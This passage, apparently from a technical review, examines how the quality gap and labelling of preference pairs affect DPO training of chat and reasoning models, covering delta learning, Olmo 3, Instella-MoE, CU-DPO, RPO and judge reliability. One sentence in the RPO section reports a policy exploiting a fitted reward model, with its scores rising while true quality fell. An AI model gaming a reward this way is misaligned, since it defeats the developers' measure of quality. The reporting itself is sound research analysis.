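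Researchers disagree about which quality gaps are most useful for training. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a clear gap is enough, even if the model can already write something better than the chosen response. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, argue that a gap can also be too large. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, argue that pairs with small gaps (margins) harm DPO but are still useful for imitation. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, conclude that the gap matters much less than the quality of the chosen response. All four groups trained on chat answers or other ordinary responses. The evidence on long reasoning traces comes from two model releases, Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE.

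### Preferring a weak response to a weaker one

Supervised fine-tuning on responses worse than a model's own usually makes the model worse. The delta learning hypothesis is that preference training on such responses can still improve the model if the chosen response is better than the rejected one in some relevant way.

Geng and colleagues tested this using the number of bold section headings in a response, which averaged 5.9 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Fine-tuning the model on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading. Pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect. The model had learned to write more headings, not to stop at three. Preference training can therefore take a model beyond its data, but this is only desirable for qualities where more is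 always better.

The idea came partly from an earlier pilot experiment in which Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback the responses of any model near or above the level of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Fine-tuning the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the remaining chosen responses lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Training it with DPO on the same preference pairs instead raised the score from 63.9 to 64.5.

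In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues compared their approach with that of Tülu 3, an openly documented model. Tülu 3's developers had strong models write the responses and GPT-4o score them. Geng and colleagues started from the same 8-billion-parameter checkpoint and prompts, but took every chosen response from a small model and every rejected response from an even smaller one in the same family. They assumed that the larger model's response was better and did not judge the responses themselves.

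| Model | GSM8K | MATH | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 75.7 | 39.6 | 18.7 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 77.7 | 63.1 | 17.8 | 57.5 |
| Tülu 3 before preference training | 76.0 | 31.2 | 12.2 | 57.2 |
| After DPO on Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 81.5 | 40.9 | 24.9 | 61.1 |
| After DPO on Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 83.4 | 42.6 | 36.1 | 63.4 |
| After DPO on the original Tülu 3 pairs | 84.2 | 42.6 | 32.8 | 63.0 |

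The Qwen pairs worked as well as the original pairs, although GPT-4o gave their chosen responses a lower rating (3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44). Generating the Qwen pairs took about 6% as much computation.

Qwen2.5-3B, though, solves twice as many MATH problems as Tülu did before preference training, so some of the gain on MATH could come from copying a stronger model. The Llama pairs are a cleaner test on GSM8K, where Llama-3.2-3B was slightly worse than Tülu and training on its responses still added 5.5 points.

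The labels did not have to be reliable for each pair. GPT-4o agreed with only 80.5% of the labels based on model size in the Qwen data, but relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o's preferences slightly lowered the average, to 62.9. The method seems to need a quality gap only on average across the dataset.

### A proof for a simple classifier

Geng and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen in logistic regression. Each input x is a random point in d dimensions, and its correct label depends on which side of a plane it falls on. A vector θ* defines this plane, and each model has its own vector. The smaller the angle between a model's vector and θ*, the more accurate the model is.

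Two teachers label each input. The better teacher's label is the chosen response and the worse teacher's is the rejected one. The loss is the log-probability of the rejected label minus that of the chosen label, so inputs on which the teachers agree contribute nothing. Averaged over all inputs, the update points in the direction

v = θ_c / |θ_c| − θ_r / |θ_r|

where θ_c and θ_r are the vectors of the better and the worse teacher. Write α for the cosine of the angle between a model's vector and θ*. The student, which starts at α_0, can improve if

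(α_c − α_r) × (1 − α_0²) − α_0 × overlap > 0

The first term is the useful signal, which is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other. The overlap measures how far v points towards the mistakes the student already makes.

Suppose the student has a cosine of 0.9 and the teachers 0.6 and 0.4, so they label 86%, 70% and 63% of inputs correctly. The useful term is 0.2 × 0.19 = 0.038. If the three models' mistakes are unrelated, the other term is typically about 0.05 in 100 dimensions, which could outweigh the useful term, but only 0.005 in 10,000 dimensions. A student with many parameters can therefore learn from two teachers much worse than itself. Training has to stop in time, because the student also learns the teachers' mistakes if it continues for longer.

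Real language models fit the proof less well, because they learn from much of the same text and are likely to share mistakes. A mistake that both teachers make cancels out of v, but one that the better teacher shares with the student and the worse teacher does not make becomes stronger. The proof also leaves out DPO's log-sigmoid, so its pairs never saturate, and it does not explain why gains would level off as the gap grows.

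### Olmo 3 Think

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) applied delta learning to long reasoning traces. Olmo 3 Think is an open reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 and 32 billion parameter versions. Its developers first fine-tuned it on about 2.3 million examples with traces from other reasoning models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They then fine-tuned a development version of the 7B model further on traces from Qwen3-32B. Its scores fell on all ten benchmarks, and the average dropped from 70.3 to 64.5.

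The same traces became useful again when paired with traces from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, and DPO on these pairs raised the average to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that the Qwen3-32B traces were worse than the data the model had already seen, so it had nothing left to gain from imitating them. But Qwen3-32B averages 83.2 on these benchmarks, far above the model in training. The result therefore shows that preference training can work where imitation fails, but not that it can work when both traces are weak. The experiment also changed only the loss, not the pairs, so we can't tell from it whether a smaller gap would have worked as well.

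For the final dataset, the developers used 200,000 prompts on mathematics, programming, science, chat and other subjects. They filtered the chosen traces by topic and removed those in which the model identified itself as another developer's model. They left the rejected traces unfiltered, because a faulty trace may provide a useful contrast. They describe no check that the chosen answers were correct, so both traces may be right on easy problems. In some pairs, the rejected trace may be better.

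Experiments with long traces are expensive, so the developers first compared prompt mixtures using responses without traces, then generated traces for only the three best mixtures. They trained for one epoch and tuned the number of pairs together with the learning rate, because they had found that stopping early was important. The table shows the results for the 32B model. LiveCodeBench tests programming, ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles, and IFEval checks whether a response follows explicit instructions, such as those about format.

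| Benchmark | Before DPO | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.5 | 76.0 | 76.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| ZebraLogic | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 |

The drop on IFEval may be smaller than it looks, since another table in *Olmo 3* gives 83.7 before DPO and 82.3 after. The score probably did fall, though, because the 7B model also got slightly worse at following instructions.

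The size of the gap may help to explain this. Of the ten benchmarks in the 7B experiment, the two Qwen models score closest on IFEval, at 87.4 and 62.3. DPO also caused the trained model's largest loss there, 4.5 points. On AIME 2025, where the Qwen models score 71.0 and 15.2, the trained model gained 7.5 points. The pattern is loose across the other benchmarks, but it is what delta learning would predict. If it holds, a single pairing of models gives a different gap for each skill, and a developer who wants to improve instruction following needs a rejected model that is bad at it.

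DPO also helped later training. The developers ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 7B model, with and without the preference stage.

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Average | AIME 2025 | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 57.6 | 45.8 | 77.9 |
| DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 48.6 | 75.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 62.4 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 64.2 | 50.2 | 82.3 |

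Reinforcement learning more than made up for the loss on IFEval. These scores come from a single evaluation run, and a third of the 2.2-point advantage of using both stages comes from GPQA, which the developers found to be their noisiest benchmark. DPO also raised the share of AIME problems the model solved at least once in up to 32 attempts, which is a better reason to expect a real benefit. If the same is true of the training problems, more of them give GRPO a gradient.

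The Olmo 3 developers did little to select preference pairs. They labelled pairs by model size alone and trained on them with DPO, and long reasoning improved. A better selection might have improved it more, but treating pairs as equally useful did not prevent the gain.

### Instella-MoE and a fault outside the data

The same kind of data at first made another model worse. AMD's Instella-MoE, released in 2026, has 16 billion parameters but uses only 2.8 billion of them for each token. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) describe training it with DPO on 150,000 pairs from the Olmo 3 dataset. The training converged, but the model's benchmark scores fell. The same recipe did not lower the scores of a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

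Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Nearly every layer contains 64 small networks, called experts, and a router picks six of them for each token. During pretraining, developers have to stop the router from sending most tokens to the same few experts. Instella-MoE's pretraining added a small penalty to the loss when the load was uneven. It also adjusted a bias for each expert between training steps, to make overused experts less likely to be picked and underused ones more likely.

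Liu and colleagues had set both mechanisms for the high learning rates of earlier stages. The peak learning rate in DPO was 8 × 10⁻⁸, more than a thousand times lower than in supervised fine-tuning. The bias adjustments do not shrink with the learning rate, so they could keep moving tokens to different experts while the experts hardly changed. DPO changed the router's top-ranked expert for 54% of tokens with load balancing on, compared with 5% with both mechanisms off. With them off, DPO improved the model's responses while preserving its reasoning.

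Liu and colleagues switched off both mechanisms together, so it is unclear which one caused the drop in accuracy, but the pairs did not cause it. Someone who saw only the drop could easily have blamed the pairs, perhaps because the quality gap seemed too large or because the traces came from another model, and might then have designed a filter to remove those that seemed harmful. The filter might even have seemed to work, since training on fewer pairs takes fewer steps and gives the routing less time to drift.

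Other settings can mislead in the same way. Liu and colleagues used a β of 5, which would saturate pairs of long traces almost immediately unless the loss divides by length. Before attributing a bad result to the data, developers could train a different kind of model on the same pairs, as Liu and colleagues did, or check whether anything besides the preference loss is changing the model.

### Gaps that are too small or too large

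Geng and colleagues made a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated a sample of each model's responses from 1 to 5. The score after DPO rose with the average rating gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points, and then levelled off.

Training on two of the datasets made the model worse. Both took their chosen responses from the 72B model and their rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model. The log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues think this drop is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the model's own, because DPO then lowers the probability of good behaviour. Pairing two excellent traces can therefore make a model worse, even if the chosen one is slightly better.

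Xiao and colleagues varied the quality gap between responses from a single model. They sampled 200 answers to each chat prompt and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt they picked the best and worst answers, the one nearest the mean score, and those nearest one and two standard deviations above and below it. These seven answers again allow 21 pairings, and the researchers used DPO to train four models on each pairing. They repeated part of the experiment with 400 answers per prompt. The table gives the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct when the chosen answer was the best of the 400.

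| Rejected answer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Worst of 400 | 42.0% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% |
| One standard deviation below the mean | 48.3% |
| At the mean | 48.2% |
| One standard deviation above the mean | 42.3% |
| Two standard deviations above the mean | 28.4% |

Xiao and colleagues recommend rejecting an answer about two standard deviations below the mean. The table shows a broad plateau more than a single best point, since differences of a point or less mean little on 805 questions. The score drops clearly only at the ends of the range, by about seven points when the very worst answer is rejected and by much more when the rejected answer is nearly as good as the chosen one. The plateau also helps to explain why sampling only five answers works well. Choosing the best and rejecting the worst of five raised the win rate from 23.8% to 45.2%, even though the worst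 of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean.

They attribute the harm from extreme pairs to saturation. The gap between the best and worst of n answers grows roughly as 2s√(2 log n), where s is the standard deviation of the scores. They put this gap into DPO's loss, which flattens when its argument is large. But that argument is the margin, which starts at zero for every pair, however large the gap. The explanation may still be right indirectly. The worst of 400 answers probably has some glaring fault, such as being off topic, and the model can learn to avoid it without learning much else. The best-against-worst pairs did reach the lowest training loss in their runs, as one would expect if the margins grew quickly.

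For long traces, the counterpart of such an answer might be a trace that repeats itself until it hits the token limit. Olmo 3 used a very large gap successfully, but its rejected traces were typical of a weak model rather than the worst of hundreds. None of these experiments varied the gap between long traces, so the specific values of 0.55 points and two standard deviations should not be carried over to them. It is also unclear what unit to measure the gap in, because a trace's score can reflect its final answer, its reasoning or both.

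Pang, Zhu and colleagues studied pairs with small gaps. About half of the pairs in UltraFeedback have a gap of less than one rating point. When they trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs at a time, sets with larger gaps gave higher win rates. Their method, MixDPO, sorts the pairs by gap, applies DPO to those with larger gaps first, and then uses the 7,387 pairs with gaps below 0.5 for supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response instead of discarding them. These pairs give little information about which response is better, but both responses may be good enough to imitate.

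MixDPO raised Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4% with plain DPO to 14.4%, but lowered its win rate on Arena-Hard from 20.4% to 16.6%. MixDPO is also sensitive to the threshold. With a threshold of 1.0, which moves 18,653 pairs to supervised fine-tuning, the AlpacaEval 2 score was 6.5%, below plain DPO's. With a threshold of 1.5, it was 3.8%, about the same as before any preference training.

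The second stage of MixDPO depends on the model still being able to gain from imitation. That was plausible for Llama-3-8B after light fine-tuning on chat data. The Olmo 3 developers had already fine-tuned their model on millions of traces, and further imitation lowered its scores, so MixDPO might also lower the scores of a model at that stage.

### How good the chosen response needs to be

Widening the gap often also means using a better chosen response, so it is hard to tell which change helps. Pan and colleagues separated the two effects using UltraFeedback prompts and the same Tülu 3 checkpoint that Geng and colleagues started from. A reward model scored the responses. The table gives average scores and the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

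| Comparison | Score of chosen response | Gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chosen response, similar large gap | −5.15 → −2.98 | 3.45 → 3.54 | 24.3% → 33.0% |
| Better chosen response, similar small gap | −6.59 → −3.56 | 1.49 → 1.34 | 21.3% → 28.4% |
| Same chosen response, wider gap | −2.98 | 1.92 → 3.54 | 31.6% → 33.0% |
| Same chosen response, wider gap | −3.56 | 1.34 → 4.51 | 28.4% → 29.2% |

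Improving the chosen response by two or three points on the reward model's scale added 7 to 9 percentage points to the win rate. Widening the gap by a similar amount added about one percentage point. The difference was smaller on GSM8K, where improving the chosen response added 0.7 and 2.8 points and widening the gap had almost no effect.

The small effect of the gap does not contradict delta learning, because even the smallest gap in this experiment may be past the point where gains level off. The large effect of the chosen response's quality is harder to reconcile with delta learning. Geng and colleagues found that this quality mattered until the chosen responses were about as good as the model's own, and very little after that. Both findings could be true if the worst chosen responses in Pan and colleagues' data were below that level.

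Pan and colleagues go further, and argue that the chosen responses set a ceiling on what DPO can achieve. They base this on a formula for the model that minimises DPO's loss. If π_w and π_l are the distributions from which the chosen and rejected responses come, and the two draws are independent, the optimal model is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × [π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x)]^(1/β)

If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, π_l cancels π_ref and the result is π_w. DPO then has the same optimum as imitating the chosen responses, so there is a ceiling. But the cancellation depends on where the rejected responses come from. The table gives an invented example in which β is 1 and a separate, weaker model generates the rejected responses.

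| Source of responses | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen responses | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Rejected responses | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| Model before training | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Optimal model after DPO | 4% | 33% | 63% |

Only 10% of the chosen responses are good, but good responses are five times as common among the chosen as among the rejected, so DPO multiplies their probability accordingly. If the rejected responses had come from the model itself, the optimum would match the first row, and the share of good responses would fall from 30% to 10%. Pan and colleagues' formula therefore allows the kind of gain Geng and colleagues observed. The Tülu model trained on Qwen pairs scored 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2, twice the score of the model that wrote its chosen responses.

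Pan and colleagues also show that when the chosen responses are fixed and the model being trained keeps generating new rejected ones, DPO's gradient is close to that of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The approximation holds when β is small. In their experiment on UltraFeedback prompts, this version of DPO reached a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for supervised fine-tuning, and the two differed by less than one point on four other benchmarks.

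A common practice is to pair a stronger model's correct trace with the trained model's own failed attempt. Such a pair can have a large quality gap, but much of what the model learns from it may be imitation. For a model like Olmo 3, which further imitation made worse, it would be better to take the rejected traces from a weaker model. If the chosen trace is also the model's own, as when a verifier sorts one model's samples into correct and incorrect, the two traces differ mainly in whether they succeed, and the model no longer learns to imitate another model's style.

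## Correct answers, sound reasoning and graded scores as labels

One trace can be better than another because it reaches the right answer or because its reasoning is sound, and these two criteria can conflict. Suppose a fifth trace for the Natalia problem, E, reads "In May she sold 48 × 2 = 96. In total she sold 96 − 24 = 72." A verifier that checks final answers accepts E and rejects B, which finds the right figure for May and then stops. Someone reading the steps would probably prefer B. A developer can also have a judge give each trace a graded score for both its answer and its steps, but any errors in the judge's scores then carry over into the labels.

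### Gaps between models and gaps within pairs

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested which of these differences a reasoning model learns from. They distinguish two kinds of quality gap. The generator-level gap is the difference in ability between the model that writes the chosen traces and the model that writes the rejected ones. The sample-level gap is the difference in quality between the two traces in a pair, and it can vary a lot even when the same two models write every pair.

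To measure sample-level gaps, they had gpt-oss-120b rate each trace from 1 to 5 on five dimensions and averaged five ratings. The table gives the average gap when s1-3B, a small reasoning model, wrote the rejected traces.

| Dimension | What the judge checks | s1-7B chosen | s1-32B chosen | Nemotron-49B chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | The trace uses the problem's numbers and constraints | 1.06 | 1.71 | 1.77 |
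| Strategy coherence | The overall plan suits the problem | 0.92 | 1.76 | 1.81 |
| Step coherence | Each step follows from the one before | 0.96 | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Computational precision | The arithmetic and signs are right | 0.85 | 1.67 | 1.69 |
| Signal-to-noise | There is little repetition or digression | 0.53 | 1.21 | 1.34 |

The model being trained was Nemotron-8B, an NVIDIA reasoning model that averages 71% on seven maths benchmarks. The two smallest s1 models, s1-7B and s1-3B, average 51% and 35%. Supervised fine-tuning on s1-7B traces made Nemotron-8B worse. DPO with s1-7B traces as chosen and s1-3B traces as rejected, with no check of the answers, improved it about as much as DPO with correct and incorrect traces from DeepSeek-R1. This is a cleaner case of delta learning than Olmo 3, whose chosen traces came from a stronger model than the one being trained.

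Lee and colleagues then kept s1-3B for the rejected traces and took the chosen ones from six models of increasing ability. Maths scores hardly changed, but science and programming scores rose. They attribute the rise to the wider gaps in the table. However, the chosen traces also got better, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the gap from that of their quality. Pan and colleagues' results on chat suggest that the quality of the chosen trace matters more.

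### Marking the wrong answer as chosen

Lee and colleagues tested the role of correct answers by sampling traces from Nemotron-4B and building four sets of preference pairs from the same 3,500 problems. They trained Nemotron-8B on each set with DPO. Before this training, Nemotron-8B scored about 71.1% on maths and 56.7% on science.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Maths | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
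| Correct | Incorrect | 73.0% | 57.3% |
| Correct | Correct | between 71.9% and 73.0% | 56.7% |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 71.9% | 57.1% |
| Incorrect | Correct | between 71.9% and 73.0% | 56.6% |

All four sets raised the maths score, even the one that always marked the wrong answer as chosen. Suppose part of the gain comes from training on these pairs regardless of which trace is marked as chosen, and the rest depends on that choice. Comparing the first and last rows shows that the first part must be at least 1.35 points and the rest at most 0.55.

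Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the model learns comes from the quality of the reasoning. But training on the reversed pairs, in which the chosen trace has the wrong answer, also helped. In most of these pairs the chosen trace probably had the worse reasoning too, because correct traces usually contain sounder reasoning than incorrect ones from the same model. This result suggests that much of the gain did not depend on preferring the trace with the correct answer or the sounder reasoning.

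### Other explanations for the gains

Nemotron-4B generated both traces in every pair across all four sets, so the gains cannot come from a difference in style between two models. Length is also an unlikely explanation. Incorrect traces tend to be longer, so reversing the labels would have reversed any preference for short traces, but the score rose with both the original and the reversed labels.

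Length may have weakened the test in another way. Lee and colleagues limited training sequences to 8,192 tokens. If the software cut off longer traces, some lost their final answers, and the model was not trained on the difference the label was based on.

A general effect of DPO is a more plausible explanation. The squeezing effect tends to move probability to the model's most likely responses, regardless of which trace the label rejects. This makes the model's output less random, much as sampling at a lower temperature would. Lee and colleagues ran their benchmarks at a temperature of 0.7, so testing the model from before DPO at a lower temperature would show how much of the gain this effect explains.

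Some of the gain may also be noise, since Lee and colleagues give no error bars. If every sampled answer were an independent draw, the standard error would be about 0.7 points for the maths average and about 1.0 for the difference between two models. The real figures are lower, because a model solves some problems every time and others never. The gain of 1.9 points from correct over incorrect traces is probably real, but the 0.8 points from two incorrect traces may not be. All four gains are measured against the same baseline score, so they would all be inflated if that score were low by chance. Lee and colleagues also kept the best-performing checkpoint from each training run. If they picked it by benchmark score, each trained model had several chances to score well, while the untrained model had only one.

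### Choosing 5,000 pairs by the quality of their reasoning

In their last experiment, Lee and colleagues ranked 16,500 pairs of s1-32B and s1-3B traces by the gap in each dimension and trained on the top 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000. Training on the full set raised the average on four hard maths benchmarks from 56.4% to about 60%. Every set of 5,000 came within 0.65 points of that, and training on 1,000 pairs raised the average by as much as 2.3 points. Step coherence was the most consistent criterion, and the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps on it matched or beat all 16,500.

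This is good evidence that 5,000 pairs can be enough, but weaker evidence that step coherence identifies the right ones, because Lee and colleagues report no comparison with 5,000 random pairs, and the sets chosen by other dimensions did nearly as well. The dimensions also overlap. The top 1,000 pairs for step coherence and for strategy coherence shared 87.1% of their pairs, compared with about 6% expected by chance. For factuality and signal-to-noise, the overlap was 28.1%. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports an even stronger overlap in a different judge's ratings of reasoning traces, with correlations of at least 0.9 between all dimensions, and therefore used only the overall score.

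Yang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Probability-Consistent Preference Optimization for Enhanced LLM Reasoning*, keep the verifier's labels but match each incorrect solution with a correct one that has similar wording and in which the model gives the shared tokens similar probabilities. A shared token with a probability of 0.90 in one solution and 0.81 in the other scores 0.81/0.90 = 0.9. The pair's score is the sum of these token scores divided by the length of the rejected solution. Training on the selected pairs with an ordinary DPO loss brought Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 81.9% on GSM8K and 31.8% on MATH-500, compared with 81.7% and 30.0% for pairs selected by correctness alone. The gain on MATH-500 is nine problems. Neither this method nor Lee and colleagues' selection for a large difference in quality has a large advantage over using correct answers or all the data.

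### Continuous-utility DPO

*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (CU-DPO) argues against giving a solution with one arithmetic slip the same label as a hopeless one. The researchers prompted a model to solve each of 450 maths problems in eight ways: directly, step by step, backwards from the goal, by an unusual method, with checks, algebraically, numerically and conceptually. A judge, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, scored each trace for correctness, efficiency and coherence, and combined these scores into one number between 0 and 1. Sound reasoning with a small slip might score 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed trace 0.2.

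Training has two phases. The first pairs the best-scoring trace for each problem with each of the other seven, giving 3,150 pairs meant to teach the model which strategy to use. For the second, the model tries to repair every trace that scored below 0.4. This phase uses another 2,680 pairs, which are meant to compare better and worse traces that use the same strategy, so that the model learns to carry it out well.

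The table shows accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on new problems from the three training sources.

| Training | DeepMath | HARDMath2 | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 42.1% | 38.5% |
| DPO with yes-or-no labels | 65.3% | 43.2% | 39.4% |
| Step-DPO | 66.8% | 44.3% | 40.1% |
| CU-DPO, first phase only | 66.1% | 43.7% | 37.8% |
| CU-DPO, both phases | 69.8% | 48.7% | 44.2% |
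| CU-DPO, then Step-DPO | 71.9% | 51.2% | 46.3% |

On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, CU-DPO scored 79.2% and yes-or-no DPO 76.1%. Six other models made similar gains in maths.

After the first phase, the model picked the strategy that the judge rated highest 76% of the time, up from 44%. But average accuracy rose by only 0.9 points, so choosing that strategy does little to produce right answers. Nearly all of the improvement came after the second phase.

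It is less clear what the second phase teaches. 74.2% of its pairs consist of two original traces, according to the paper's statistics. Each problem had only one original trace per strategy, so those pairs must compare different strategies. The most common second-phase pairings, such as numerical against step by step, confirm this. The comparison with ordinary DPO also does not isolate the effect of graded scores, because CU-DPO adds repaired traces and a second round of training as well.

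The reported precision is doubtful too. The paper reports a DeepMath score of 64.2% for the untrained model, but the model answered 150 problems per source without random sampling, so the nearest possible scores are 64.0% and 64.7%. The paper also gives p-values below 0.0001 for CU-DPO's lead over ordinary DPO. With three training runs, its test statistics correspond to two-sided p-values of about 0.003 to 0.005, just above the paper's corrected threshold of 0.0024.

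### How many comparisons a score replaces

CU-DPO claims that scoring eight traces is about 24 times as efficient as learning their order from comparisons. The proof in the appendix assumes that pairs are drawn at random, with repeats, until every pair has come up at least once. Eight traces make only 28 pairs, but seeing them all takes about 110 random draws on average.

| Way to rank eight traces | Judgements needed |
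|---|---|
| Score each trace | 8 |
| Sort them, choosing each comparison in light of the last | at most 16 |
| Compare every pair once | 28 |
| Draw pairs at random until all have come up | about 110 |

According to the appendix, sorting needs far fewer comparisons but is impractical when labels are collected in batches, because it requires each result before the next comparison. Comparing every pair once avoids that problem. The proof treats comparisons as noiseless, so 28 of them give the complete order, and using scores instead reduces the number of labels by a factor of 3.5 at most. With noisy judgements, both scores and comparisons need repeating, and the reduction depends on which are more reliable.

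### Whether the implicit rewards match the scores

A second theorem states that when DPO reaches its minimum, the margin of each pair equals the difference between the two scores. The proof needs the labels to be random. If the scores differ by d, the better trace must be the chosen one with probability σ(d), and the average loss is then

−σ(d) × log σ(m) − (1 − σ(d)) × log σ(−m)

This has its minimum at m = d, as in the theorem. But CU-DPO always marks the higher-scoring trace as chosen, so the loss becomes DPO's usual −log σ(m), which has no minimum at any finite m.

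The difference is large because the scores lie between 0 and 1. For traces that score 0.9 and 0.6, σ(0.3) is 0.57, so random labelling would mark the worse trace as preferred 43% of the time, and training would settle at a margin of 0.3. With CU-DPO's labels, the pair still has a gradient weight of 0.43 at that margin, so training continues to push the traces apart. The same loss applies to a pair whose scores differ by 0.02. The graded scores determine which pairs enter the training data and which trace is chosen, but the loss uses only a yes-or-no label.

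The paper reports that the learned implicit rewards rise almost linearly with the scores, with an R² of 0.97. A run that stops early can produce such a fit. The fit does not confirm the theorem, which also requires a slope of 1.

### Training towards a target gap

Reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO) does put the size of the gap into the loss. NVIDIA introduced it in the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) to prevent the overfitting that comes from DPO's endless widening of the margin. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, describe it as a family of losses that move the margin towards a target, η × (r_w − r_l), where the rewards come from a separate reward model and η sets their scale. In the main version, a pair's gradient weight is

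σ(target) − σ(m)

The weight is zero when the margin equals the target and negative when the margin exceeds it. DPO is the special case where every target is infinite.

| Margin | DPO | RPO, target 1 | RPO, target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.22 | 0 |

Pairs with a small quality gap therefore start with less weight and stop influencing training sooner. If the targets were the score differences, this loss would have the minimum that CU-DPO's theorem describes. The loss still doesn't correct for length, because the margin is a sum over tokens and long pairs reach their targets after tiny changes per token.

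Sun and colleagues used chat prompts to compare DPO with RPO, which also takes into account the size of the quality gap in each pair. They treated a large reward model's scores as the true measure of quality, so the scores in the training data were exact, which is the best case for a graded method. Even so, using the gap sizes brought no visible benefit. An 8-billion-parameter model beat its starting version 70.5% of the time after DPO and 69.1% after RPO, and a 70-billion-parameter model did so 81.7% of the time after DPO and 78.7% after RPO.

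Errors in the scores had a much larger effect. In online training with RPO, the smaller model reached a win rate of 78.6% with the true reward model but only 57.3% with one fitted to the preference pairs. As training went on, the fitted model's scores kept rising while the true scores fell. Such errors may do less harm in offline methods, because fixed pairs give a model less opportunity to exploit them.

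NVIDIA has also used RPO in reasoning models, though mainly to make them better at chat. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) reports that two rounds of online RPO raised a 49-billion-parameter model's score on Arena-Hard from 69.1 to 88.1. The smaller Nano model was trained in two offline rounds on its own responses, the first to give users better control over whether it reasons and the second to improve instruction following.

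### How often judges misread long traces

A judge of reasoning has to find mistakes in steps that are presented as correct. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to competition problems in which people have marked every wrong step. The measure was balanced F1, which combines the share of wrong steps that a judge flags with the share of sound steps that it accepts. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 83.9, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 73.7. The judge that Lee and colleagues used, gpt-oss-120b, scored lower than both.

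Opus 4.6 flagged 62.5% of the wrong steps and, judging by its other scores, accepted about 90% of the sound ones. If its errors were independent, it would accept every step of a flawless 41-step trace only about 1% of the time. A score that fell with every flagged step would therefore penalise longer traces even if all their steps were sound.

Much of this error seems to be random. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b that pooled or debated their findings did better than Opus 4.6 alone, at 8% to 16% of the cost. Averaging five ratings, as Lee and colleagues did, should also reduce random error.

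Averaging cannot remove a bias that affects every rating. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked models to judge a set of answers to factual questions. Only 23.2% of the answers were correct, but Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of them when it saw the answers alone and 88.0% when it also saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made better use of the reasoning, which lowered its acceptance rate from 43.0% to 18.8%, although it also rejected more correct answers. Reasoning from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, made every judge more likely to accept wrong answers. Some of the widening gaps that Lee and colleagues measured may therefore reflect how convincing the stronger models sound. CU-DPO's judge is about the size of Qwen3-8B, so it may be just as easy to mislead.

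Human labels are also imperfect. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), which introduced another benchmark of this kind, warns of subjective bias in its annotations. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a researcher and two frontier models rated 30 traces about planning chemistry experiments, and their agreement on predictive reasoning was only 0.675.

CU-DPO's figures allow a rough comparison between the judge's scoring error and the information lost in a yes-or-no label. The judge's repeated scores for the same trace had a standard deviation of 0.087. If the noise is normal and independent, the judge puts two traces in the wrong order less than 1% of the time when their true scores differ by 0.30, but 21% of the time when they differ by 0.10. A label that is wrong 21% of the time carries about a quarter as much information as a reliable one. In CU-DPO's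 second phase, 43% of the pairs have measured differences below 0.15.

A verifier's label is therefore usually the safer choice when only one of two traces has the right answer. A verifier gives two correct traces, such as A and E, the same label, but a judge could score E lower because its reasoning makes no sense. Judges are most useful for such pairs, provided the difference in score is well above the noise.

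## Choosing pairs by their value to the current model

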